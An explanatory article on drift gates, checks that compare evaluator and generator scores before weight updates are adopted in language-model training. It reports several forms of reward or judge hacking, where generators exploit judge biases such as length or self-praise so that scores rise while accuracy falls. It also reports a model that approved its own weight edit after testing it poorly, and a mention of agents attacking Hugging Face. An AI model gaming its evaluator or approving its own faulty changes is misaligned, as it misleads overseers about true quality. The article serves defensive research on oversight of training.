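# Drift monitoring between evaluator and generator scores as a gate before weight updates

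## Generators, evaluators and the decision to update weights

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called its weights, to turn a text prompt into an answer. Developers first fit the weights to a huge body of text, then adjust them to make the answers more accurate or more helpful. In much of this later training, one model answers prompts, a second model (or the same one under different instructions) scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A drift gate tracks the scores over time and uses them to allow or block the next change to the weights.

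The generator is the model that writes the answers and whose weights change during training. The technical literature usually calls it the policy. The evaluator is the model or procedure that scores those answers, and an evaluator that is itself a language model is usually called a judge. A candidate update is a new set of weights that the algorithm has computed but not yet substituted for the old set. The gate is the rule that accepts, rejects or postpones a candidate update, or halts training.

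### One round of training

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters (weights), on school mathematics problems. At each step, the generator wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply Yes or No to whether the final answer was right. The score was how strongly the judge favoured Yes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

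The algorithm then compared the eight answers to the same problem with one another. From each score r it subtracted the mean of the group, and it divided the result by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the evaluator scores four answers at 0.9 and the other four at 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 would have produced the same advantages. The update depends on how the evaluator scores the answers relative to each other, whether or not the four it favours are correct. The updated model then generates the next 64 answers.

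In reinforcement learning, the generator produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Many training methods add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Wang's runs did not use this penalty.

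Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) fits the weights to these pairs with a cross-entropy loss, which ordinary classifiers also use, and needs no reinforcement learning. Here the evaluator picks the winner and the loser.

### Why a rising score can mislead

The evaluator's average score tends to go up during training because the algorithm is designed to raise it. The developer wants correct or useful answers, and the score is only a proxy for that. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. The bias term covers everything the judge favours for bad reasons, such as length or flattery. The paper defines reward hacking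 as the state in which the average bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls. A developer who sees only the total score cannot distinguish reward hacking from real improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator trains on the reward model's scores. Human labels cost too much to track true quality throughout a run, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised the generator against a proxy, using the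 gold model only to score the results.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and went down. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. But α and β describe the gold curve, and in an ordinary run nobody has a gold curve to fit. The proxy score goes on rising straight through the point where training should have stopped.

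Gao and colleagues explain the gap between proxy score and true quality by two mechanisms. The first is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any gain in the score is real. Such noise shrinks the real gain but never reverses it. They attribute most of the reversal, where true quality falls as the score rises, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

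"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty as a remedy for overoptimization and found that, in its setup, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score obtainable at a given distance from the initial policy. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Its gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

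*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with language-model judges that score without reasoning first. The training judge's scores climbed, mostly to the maximum, while a stronger judge's scores began to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form fits preference optimisation, so removing the separate reward model does not help either. A stronger judge is also not a safe substitute for the truth. When Liu and colleagues trained against judges that reason before scoring, the stronger judge rated the results highly too, but inspection showed that the answers exploited weaknesses in the stronger judge itself.

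Accuracy does not always rise before it falls. In Wang's experiments, the judge's acceptance rate rose with no detectable gain in accuracy at any point. When a 3-billion-parameter judge scored the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 in 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Under a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy held at 0.33. As a control, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger generator then gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, so its flat accuracy under judges was due to the judges. The smaller generator still showed no detectable gain, so part of its failure to improve may be due to the short training recipe.

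Training against a flawed judge can leave a generator worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generator on medical questions, using a judge they had deliberately altered to give a bonus to answers that praise themselves. The generator's score on the HealthBench benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without the planted flaw raised the score to 47.4.

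### One model in both roles

All these evaluators were frozen, meaning their weights and instructions stayed the same throughout. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this as a bottleneck, because a frozen reward model cannot improve as the generator does. They used one model as both generator and evaluator, introducing what is now called self-rewarding training.

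"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers to produce M1. For each new prompt, M1 wrote four candidate answers and graded each one three times, using a five-point scale set out in its instructions. The three grades were averaged to give the answer's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, and prompts where the two scores tied were dropped. Preference optimisation on 3,964 of these pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and graded its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs, and another round of training on those produced M3.

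By GPT-4's verdict, the share of answers that beat those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. The grading improved as well: M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs, M3 on 81.7%. These are encouraging numbers from a short experiment. The average answer also more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues noted that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. They ran three iterations in a single setting and left open whether reward hacking could occur in such a loop. (Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, has since documented a self-judging loop where the pass rate climbs and accuracy does not.)

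This design makes scores harder to compare over time because the evaluator now changes too. A 4 from M1 and a 4 from M2 come from different evaluators, so a higher average in the second round may be due to better answers or a more lenient grader. The same problem arises in loops that train the judging directly, such as the successor method that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes.

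### Where a gate can stand

A plain training loop computes new weights and adopts them in one operation. A gate separates these steps and can operate at any of several intervals.

The finest interval is the single step. A gate there checks every change, but in a loop like Wang's it has only 64 new scores to use, and one step's drift is hard to distinguish from chance. A round is coarser. In self-rewarding training, for instance, it covers all the training from M1 to M2 and includes thousands of scored answers. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights that the training program saves at fixed intervals, falls between the two. Yuan and colleagues saved one every 200 steps and had an outside model, Claude 2, compare each checkpoint's answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous checkpoint to decide when to stop. They called this early stopping, but it is effectively a checkpoint gate.

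The right interval between checks depends on how quickly training goes wrong, which varies widely. In the six runs where Wang and colleagues saw their planted flaws take hold, onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. A gate that ran only every 200 steps would not have checked the earliest case until 132 steps after onset.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the simplest form of a gate on whole rounds. A model with 27 billion parameters writes programs that construct small edits to its own weights, producing eight candidates per round. Each candidate answers 500 hidden problems four times, and the system averages its per-problem gains over the current model. If the best candidate's average gain is above zero, the system merges it; otherwise it keeps the old weights. Over five rounds, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10,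 0.70 and 0 points. The 0.10-point gain is two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. On 500 other problems not used for selection, the total gain was 1.45 points instead of 2.50.

Zhang and Li could grade against known answers, so their grading standard cannot drift. They also sampled 16,000 answers per round for the candidates alone. In judge-scored training, most prompts have no answer key, and a gate usually has to work with fewer samples.

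The drift check belongs between scoring and the adoption of new weights. Before scoring, there is nothing to compare. After adoption, the new weights write the next batch of answers, and in a self-rewarding loop they also grade them, so an error gets into the material for every later update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools, where the loss from one harmful update may persist through the rounds that follow. A developer can go back to an old checkpoint but loses everything computed since. Rejecting a candidate before adoption wastes one step or one round, while finding the fault in the finished model can waste the whole run. The longest runs of Liu and colleagues took 1,200 steps and about 120 hours on 32 graphics processors, with another 32 to run the reasoning judges.

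Such gates have no standard name or design. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), on robotics, uses "admission rule, or gate". *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses "acceptance rules", *Masked Erosion* (2026) uses "acceptance gates", and *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses "release gates". Much of this work changes an agent's prompts, tools or surrounding code but not its weights, so its results apply to weight training only by analogy. The drift gate is best understood as one family of these gates, distinguished by the drift statistic it monitors, which it computes from evaluator scores over time.

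Gates require computation, and a strict one also rejects good updates along with bad ones. In the robotics paper, Ma and Wu fed the same stream of candidate updates to two gates in a simulated pushing task. The more cautious gate admitted none of them, and the other admitted 31.6%. In separate runs where the robot kept learning from its own updates, it learned better by adopting every update than by using either gate. This is only one constructed task, but it is a reason not to assume that having a gate is always better than having none.

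A lax gate's failures are harder to notice. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a theoretical study of programs that propose changes to themselves, shows that accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. A gate that uses only the score being optimized in training would accept all of those updates, so it needs at least one other number for comparison.

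## Which scores are compared, and what a gap between them means

"Drift between evaluator and generator" can refer to at least five quantities, and some can rise while others fall in the same run. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, a is an answer, and E(x, a) is the evaluator's score for a, between 0 and 1. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark a model before and after an update.

### Five drift statistics

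The cheapest statistic is the evaluator's mean score over time:

y(t) = (1/n) Σ E_t(x_i, a_i), where the generator at time t wrote the n answers a_i

Training produces these scores anyway, so tracking their mean takes almost no extra work. A sudden jump shows that something has changed, but it could be the generator, the evaluator or the prompts.

Another statistic compares the evaluator's score with the generator's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a developer can check whether the answers it finds likely are also the ones the evaluator approves. *RankAlign* (2025) makes this comparison in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the opposite:

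g = log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the generator's probability of answering a to prompt x

v = log [P(Yes) / P(No)], from the evaluator's reply when asked whether a is correct

ρ = the Pearson correlation of g and v over many question–answer pairs

This requires access to the probabilities inside both models. A low correlation is also not necessarily a fault because, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out, a question may have several correct answers. If helium and oganesson are both correct, a perfect evaluator gives each a Yes with probability near 1, but the generator has to divide its probability between them and is unlikely to do so equally. The generator also gives some wrong answers a high probability, partly because they are short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt. Finally, ρ cannot detect a uniform change in leniency, because adding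 the same amount to the evaluator's log-odds on every answer leaves the correlation unchanged.

The judge–truth gap compares the evaluator's verdicts with trusted labels:

gap = share of answers the evaluator accepts − share of answers that are correct

For graded scores, the equivalent is the average of E(x, a) − h(x, a), where h is a human rating of the same answer. This is the only one of the five statistics that compares the evaluator with the truth. Most training prompts lack the labels it needs, so developers often use a small, fixed set of labelled items. The gap can be zero even when the evaluator is useless. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the evaluator accepts 20 of those and all 40 wrong ones. It accepts 60 answers in total, so the gap is zero. Zhou therefore also tracks discrimination, which is the acceptance rate on correct answers minus the acceptance rate on wrong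 ones. Here it is 0.33 − 1.00 = −0.67.

The evaluator shift compares the current evaluator with an earlier one on the same answers:

shift = (1/n) Σ [E_1(x_i, a_i) − E_0(x_i, a_i)]

The generator cannot affect this number because the answers are identical. The developer needs a saved copy of the old evaluator, including its instructions, or at least its saved scores. Saved scores cover only old answers, so the developer cannot use them to tell how the old evaluator would have scored new ones.

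The change in the mean score can be a poor guide to how individual scores changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, rescored about 1,500 assistant responses after replacing one Gemini judge with another. The mean correctness score changed by −0.008, but only 70% of the responses kept the same score. Li also tested the original judge with instructions to grade more strictly. On a set of summaries, the mean overall score fell by 0.23 and only 26% of the scores stayed the same, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.84. The stricter instructions mostly shifted the scores and left the ranking of the summaries largely intact.

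Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, sort changes in an evaluator's scores into three kinds. In an origin change, all scores move up or down together. In an order change, some answers swap places. In a loss of resolution, the evaluator gives nearly everything the same score. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, without training any generator. Each version scored the proposals twice, because an evaluator that samples its replies does not produce exactly the same scores each time. For the Qwen and Gemma evaluators, two passes of the same version had a rank agreement of 0.68 to 0.82 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order. Agreement between versions was lower, at 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma. Without the repeat passes, a developer might have attributed all of the reordering to the new version.

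The last of the five statistics leaves the evaluator out and measures the distance between the old and new generators:

D = the average, over answers a written by G_1, of log G_1(a | x) − log G_0(a | x)

D is the KL divergence with the previous generator as the reference. Computing it requires the probabilities that both generators assign to the answers. For a single answer, the log-ratio of these probabilities shows whether training has made that answer more or less likely. Stranges and Yang (2026) explain in *What Is Missing* that preference optimisation treats the same log-ratio, measured against its reference model, as the answer's implied reward. Changes in the evaluator cannot distort D, but a large D can accompany better or worse answers. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Some gates instead use a composite measure of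 change, such as the Goal Drift Index.

### Why one series of scores cannot locate a change

Suppose a developer has only the mean score. Averaged over many answers, the noise in Wang and colleagues' model of a judge's score largely cancels, which leaves true quality, q(t), plus bias, b(t):

y(t) = q(t) + b(t)

Adding any function c(t) to q and subtracting it from b leaves their sum unchanged, so the new pair fits the data exactly as well as the old one. Statisticians call such a split unidentifiable. If the mean rises from 0.60 to 0.72, quality may have risen by 0.12 under a constant bias. Quality may also have stayed the same while the bias grew by 0.12, or fallen by 0.05 while the bias grew by 0.17. Scoring more answers gives a more precise estimate of y but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

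The error b can change even when the evaluator is frozen, because b is the evaluator's average error on the current answers, and those answers change. Zhou froze a judge and measured how often it accepted wrong answers to school mathematics problems, before and after a 4-billion-parameter generator trained on its own judgments. The rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers barely changed.

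Li notes that when a product is already in use, a team that blames the wrong model either withdraws a working version or dismisses a real regression. Telling the two causes apart requires another measurement with one of the models held fixed.

### The crossed comparison

The crossed comparison holds each model fixed in turn. The developer picks one set of prompts, has the old and new generators answer all of them, and has the old and new evaluators score both sets of answers. This produces four means, as in this constructed example:

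| | Old generator | New generator | Credit to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| New evaluator | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Evaluator shift | +0.10 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

An ordinary training log would contain only the 0.60 from before the update and the 0.72 from after it. The two cells it omits show that most of the 0.12 rise comes from the evaluator. On identical answers, the new evaluator scores about 0.10 higher than the old one. The change in the generator raises the score by 0.03 under the old evaluator and 0.02 under the new one.

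In self-rewarding training, one saved copy of the previous model can serve as both the old evaluator and the old generator, so the extra work is mostly scoring. If the evaluator is frozen, only the top row applies.

The credits and shifts do not add up in a unique way. If the developer changes the generator first and the evaluator second, the rise splits into 0.03 + 0.09. In the other order it splits into 0.10 for the evaluator and 0.02 for the generator. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) discusses this problem for the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists use to divide a difference in outcomes between its causes. The two orders disagree by the interaction:

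interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0.72 − 0.63 − 0.70 + 0.60 = −0.01

Each order assigns the whole interaction to one cause. Reporting the interaction separately is clearer: 0.03 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.12. The developer could also average the two orders, which gives 0.025 to the generator and 0.095 to the evaluator, but this hides the disagreement between them.

An interaction of −0.01 means that the new evaluator's scores show slightly less improvement in the generator than the old evaluator's do. If the generator trained against the old evaluator, part of its gain may come from habits that only the old evaluator rewards. The new evaluator may also have less room left at the top of its scale, or the difference may be noise. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, its mean over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the effect.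 Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 3,600 prompts.

The table separates the two changes without showing which evaluator is right. To see why, write each cell as the true quality of that generator's answers plus the evaluator's bias on them:

score = q(generator) + b(evaluator, generator)

Subtracting two cells in the same column cancels q, so the evaluator shift is the difference in bias between the two evaluators. Subtracting two cells in the same row does not cancel the bias, so the credit of 0.03 is the true change in quality plus any change in the old evaluator's bias from the old answers to the new ones. The same four scores could therefore come from any of three histories. True quality may have risen from 0.60 to 0.63, in which case the old evaluator was right and the new one is lenient. It may have risen from 0.70 to 0.72, in which case the old evaluator was too harsh.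 Or it may have fallen from 0.50 to 0.45 while both evaluators gave the new generator higher scores for writing longer answers.

The interaction does not contain q. If it is real, at least one evaluator's bias differs between the old and new answers, so at least one of the credits misstates the change in quality. An interaction of zero is weaker evidence, because both evaluators may be wrong by the same amount.

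The developer also can't make the scores comparable by subtracting 0.10 from every score the new evaluator produces. That may correct the average, but it doesn't correct the scores of individual answers. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, Zhang and Yang fitted the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones, and it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. A gate that selects training pairs or picks the best of several candidates depends on those individual scores.

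### Four cases

A new evaluator can be both stricter and better than the old one, and Zhang and Yang's comparison of Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 comes close to this case. On 48 test proposals, the new judge scored 0.30 standard deviations lower on average, but it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better, at 3.92 compared with 1.00 for the old judge. A gate on the mean score would register the decline, and the evaluator shift would correctly show that it came from the evaluator, but the improvement is visible only with the labels. The added strictness is uncertain, because on 220 other proposals it was only 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

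That average is small, but scores moved a lot in both directions. The new Gemma judge scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If a generator improved from the weakest third to the strongest, the new judge would measure a gain 1.23 standard deviations larger than the old judge would. This would appear in a crossed table as a large positive interaction, but here it would be a sign that the new judge is better at telling weak proposals from strong ones. A gate that treated every interaction as evidence of reward hacking would block the update.

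**A gap can close because both models now make the same error.** Suppose a generator answers "Sydney" with probability 0.8 when asked for the capital of Australia, and the evaluator gives that answer a 0.1 probability of being correct. The models share weights, and after an update the evaluator gives it 0.8. The gap has closed, but the answer is still wrong. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of health would count this as progress. A crossed table would at least show that the new evaluator scores the same answer higher than the old one did, but not whether the change is a correction or a new error.

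Agreement between separate evaluators can mislead in the same way. In Zhou's experiment, the self-judge accepted 65% of the generator's wrong answers before training and 91% after. Gemma 3 12B, a judge from another model family, accepted 76% before and 92% after. The difference between the judges shrank from 11 percentage points to 1 because the generator's wrong answers had become convincing to both. During the same training, the judge–truth gap widened from 0.51 to 0.74.

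A change in prompt difficulty can move the mean score even when neither model has changed. If answers to easy prompts score 0.80 on average and answers to hard ones 0.40, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.60. If the next batch is 80% easy, its mean is 0.72, the same rise of 0.12 as in the crossed example. The mean may also stay flat while the generator improves, if training moves on to harder prompts at the same time.

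The crossed comparison avoids the problem by using the same prompts in all four cells. With only past logs to work from, a developer can divide the change into parts, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) does for differences between two groups. Let w be the share of prompts at each level of difficulty and s the mean score at that level:

change = Σ (w_1 − w_0) s_0 + Σ w_0 (s_1 − s_0) + Σ (w_1 − w_0)(s_1 − s_0)

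The three terms measure the change in the mix of prompts, the change in scores on the old mix, and the interaction between them. In the example, the change in mix accounts for the full 0.12. The result depends on how the developer models the relationship between prompts and scores. The original version assumes it is linear, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that common generalisations of that version can assign the difference to the wrong cause. The difficulty labels also can't come from the evaluator's current scores, because a more lenient evaluator would then make the prompts look easier.

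*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a self-rewarding loop that also trains the model's judging. To see how the judge changed, its developers had successive versions score responses from the original model. After two rounds of training, the mean score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Because the responses always came from the same model, the rise reflects a change in the judge. It also left less than 0.3 points for any later improvement, and the paper reports that scores close to the maximum made further progress hard to detect.

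An evaluator can give less credit for an improvement when scores are already near the top of its scale. In the crossed example, the old evaluator had 0.40 of its scale left above the old generator's score, and the new evaluator had 0.30. Their credits of 0.03 and 0.02 are 7.5% and 6.7% of that room. These percentages are close, so most of the −0.01 interaction could come from the shape of the scale.

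Scores can bunch below the maximum too. When Stranges and Yang had a judge rate answers from 1 to 10, most ratings were 7, 8 or 9, and 43% of the pairs they compared were ties. In the most extreme case, from Zhang and Yang's study, the judge was changed from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so only the step from reading a proposal to scoring it had failed. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old judge. The mean of such scores would barely change whatever the generator did, so a gate that monitors the mean also has to monitor the spread and the share of ties.

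## How a gate is built into the training loop

A gate has to keep both the current weights and the candidate weights so that it can compare the two models. It also needs a rule for inconclusive comparisons, which are common because the scores are noisy.

### From candidate to decision

The full procedure is a composite of several published designs, each of which uses only some of the steps:

1. Compute the candidate on a branch: copy the current weights and run the update on the copy.
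2. Freeze the candidate, so that the weights under test are exactly the weights that may go into use.
3. Have the candidate and the current model answer the same fresh prompts, and score both sets of answers with the same evaluator.
4. Compute the drift statistic and its margin of error.
5. Apply a decision rule chosen before the scores came in.
6. Record the decision and everything needed to repeat it.
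7. Adopt the candidate, or discard it and restore the state from before the branch.

Giving both models the same prompts removes most of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, call this a paired test. For each prompt i they subtract the current model's mean score from the candidate's, which gives d_i, and then compute

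change = mean of the d_i

standard error = (standard deviation of the d_i) / √m, where m is the number of prompts

Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and the two models' scores are correlated at 0.8. If both models are scored on the same 500 prompts, the standard error of the change in mean score is 0.0085. If each model is scored on a separate set of 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.019, and reducing it to 0.0085 would take 2,500 prompts per model.

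The prompts have to be fresh because a loop that keeps selecting updates on the same items starts to fit those items. This is one reason Zhang and Li's gate could show a larger gain on its selection problems than on other problems.

If the evaluator has changed too, the developer can treat the new evaluator as a second candidate with its own test. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The generator's weights never change, but further training updates the judge, and each updated judge must be evaluated before it scores images in the loop. Han, Wang and colleagues have proposed repeating this cycle but have not yet done so. The system also tests new prompting strategies in pairs, with the same request and random seed, first on calibration tasks and then on held-out ones.

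The record should identify both sets of weights, the evaluator and its instructions, the prompts, the seeds, the scores and the threshold. Saving the answers as well lets a later evaluator score them again, which the crossed comparison requires.

To fully undo a rejected update, the program has to save and restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The optimiser is the algorithm that computes each change to the weights, and many optimisers keep running averages of past changes. If those averages still include the rejected update, the next step partly repeats it.

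A gate can produce five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the training program does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Replaces the current model with the candidate | The scores satisfy the rule |
| Reject | Discards the candidate and keeps the current model | The evidence counts against the candidate |
| Pause | Changes no weights and collects more scores | The evidence is too thin |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier checkpoint | New evidence counts against an update already in use |
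| Call a person | Stops until someone decides | The cause is unclear, or rejections keep recurring |

After a rejection, something has to change before the next attempt, such as the training batch or the step size, because the same weights, data and seeds would produce much the same candidate. After a rollback, the developer also has to discard any training data or grades that the faulty model produced. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving a checkpoint every cycle and having a person review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles.

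Companies also stop training after incidents. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again in September after further incidents. A drift gate is meant to act earlier, using measurements made before an update goes into use.

### Two default rules

Every gate needs a default for the cases where the evidence settles nothing. A default-proceed rule adopts the candidate unless there is evidence of harm, and a default-hold rule keeps the current model unless there is evidence of improvement. If the number under watch is accuracy on labelled prompts, the rules can take this form:

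default-proceed: block only if change + 1.645 × standard error < 0

default-hold: adopt only if change − 1.645 × standard error > 0

The factor 1.645 sets a 5% error rate for an update that makes no difference. Default-proceed blocks such an update 5% of the time and therefore adopts it 95% of the time, while default-hold, applied to the same scores, adopts it only 5% of the time.

Suppose the d_i have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how often each rule makes its typical mistake with few prompts and with many:

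| | 64 prompts | 2,500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default-proceed adopts an update that costs 3 points of accuracy | 88% | 9% |
| Default-hold refuses an update that gains 3 points of accuracy | 88% | 9% |

With 64 prompts, the number of scores in one of Wang's training steps, both rules mostly apply their defaults. Default-proceed lets harmful updates through one after another, and ten of them would add up to a loss of 30 points. Default-hold stalls training. A default-proceed gate that never fires produces the same log whether the updates are harmless or the test is too weak to detect the harm, so the log can look reassuring either way.

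A common compromise is to tolerate a small loss. The gate might adopt a candidate if the data rule out a loss of more than 2 points:

change − 1.645 × standard error > −0.02

With 2,500 prompts, this compromise admits any candidate with a measured change above −0.4 points. With 64 prompts, it requires a measured gain of more than 8.3 points, so it is still a strict default-hold rule when evidence is scarce.

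Whether the gate should proceed or hold by default depends on how much damage a bad update would do. With a frozen evaluator and recent checkpoints, a developer can usually recover from one bad step, so proceeding by default may be tolerable if a more thorough check follows soon. In a self-rewarding loop, a bad update also damages the grading of later answers, which favours holding by default. Statistical Gödel Machines hold by default, adopting a change to themselves only after a statistical test of improvement.

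Zhang and Li's gate requires only a positive average, which alone is not evidence of improvement. If all eight candidates in a round were worthless and their measurement errors were independent, the best would still pass 99.6% of the time.

### Match games as a gate

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind described in 2017, had a default-hold gate, which kept the current network unless a new one clearly beat it. Every 1,000 training steps, a new checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then played 25,000 games against itself per iteration to generate games for further training. The developers wanted the best available training data, and they set the threshold above 50% to avoid selecting on noise alone.

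The margin limited the effect of luck. If the games were independent, a checkpoint exactly as strong as the best network would have passed about 2% of the time. But small improvements usually failed too. A checkpoint that would win 52% of games in the long run had about a 1 in 10 chance of passing, and one that would win 55% had about an even chance.

Optimisation, testing and self-play ran in parallel. When a checkpoint failed its match, the optimiser kept training the latest network rather than returning to the old weights. The gate controlled which network generated the training data. A judge-scored loop could use the same arrangement, with a suspect model continuing to train but only an approved one generating or grading answers. This limits contamination of the data without stopping the run, but the suspect model may drift further as it trains.

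AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, had no such gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that is updated continually "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete". The latest weights always generate the games, with no evaluation step or selection of a best player. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. That result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gate, because the programs also differed in other ways, such as their use of the Go board's symmetries.

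A training loop for Go can work well without a gate. The rules determine who has won, so a network cannot raise its score by misleading the evaluator. A loop scored by a judge lacks this protection.

### A check before a model edits itself

Fan and colleagues let a language model, Qwen3.5 27B, edit its own weights directly, without any training algorithm. The model received graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could inspect its weights, run code and test its edits up to 20 times per session. The grading used known answers, so there was no judge whose scores could drift.

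In the first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit an edit. The second version added an outside check. The researchers' software tested the finished edit once on 256 reserved problems, which the model could not read, and compared it with the unedited model on the same problems and seeds. The model saw the result and then chose to submit or withdraw. In three of the first eight sessions it had already dropped every edit before the check. The other five went as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

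| Session | Gain on the check, in points | Decision | Gain on 490 held-out problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (1.2) | Submit | 0.5, not significant |
| 2 | 6.6 (1.5) | Submit | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 (1.2) | Withdraw | Not measured |
| 6 | 0.2 (1.2) | Withdraw | Not measured |
| 8 | 2.5 (1.2) | Submit | 6.6 |

Without the check, the one edit that the 27B model submitted raised held-out accuracy by 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%. The difference between 1.1 and 6.6 points can't be credited to the check, which can remove a bad edit but not improve one. The second version also let the model compare up to four edits side by side, told it to test their parts separately and gave it more time. The visible effect of the check is the two withdrawals. Nobody evaluated the withdrawn edits on the held-out problems, so withdrawing them may have been a good decision or a missed gain.

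The check was also a poor predictor of the size of a gain. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 got the same result on the check, but one gained 0.5 points on the held-out problems and the other gained 6.6. This may be partly because the check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), while the final evaluation allowed 16,384. Many of the model's failures were answers that ran out of space, so the limit affected the fault that the edits were meant to repair. A gate should therefore test a model under the conditions in which it will be used.

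The choice of baseline was also risky. Each session started from the original weights, and the check compared the edit with those weights, even though every submitted edit replaced the model then in use. After session 2 raised accuracy by 4.0 points, a later edit that gained only 1 point over the original weights could have passed the check and made the model in use worse. This did not happen in the eight sessions, because each submitted edit was better than the last.

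The smaller 9B model, which approved its own changes without an outside check, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already failed, so the test could not show a loss of accuracy. Even a small paired test on ordinary problems would have revealed the drop.

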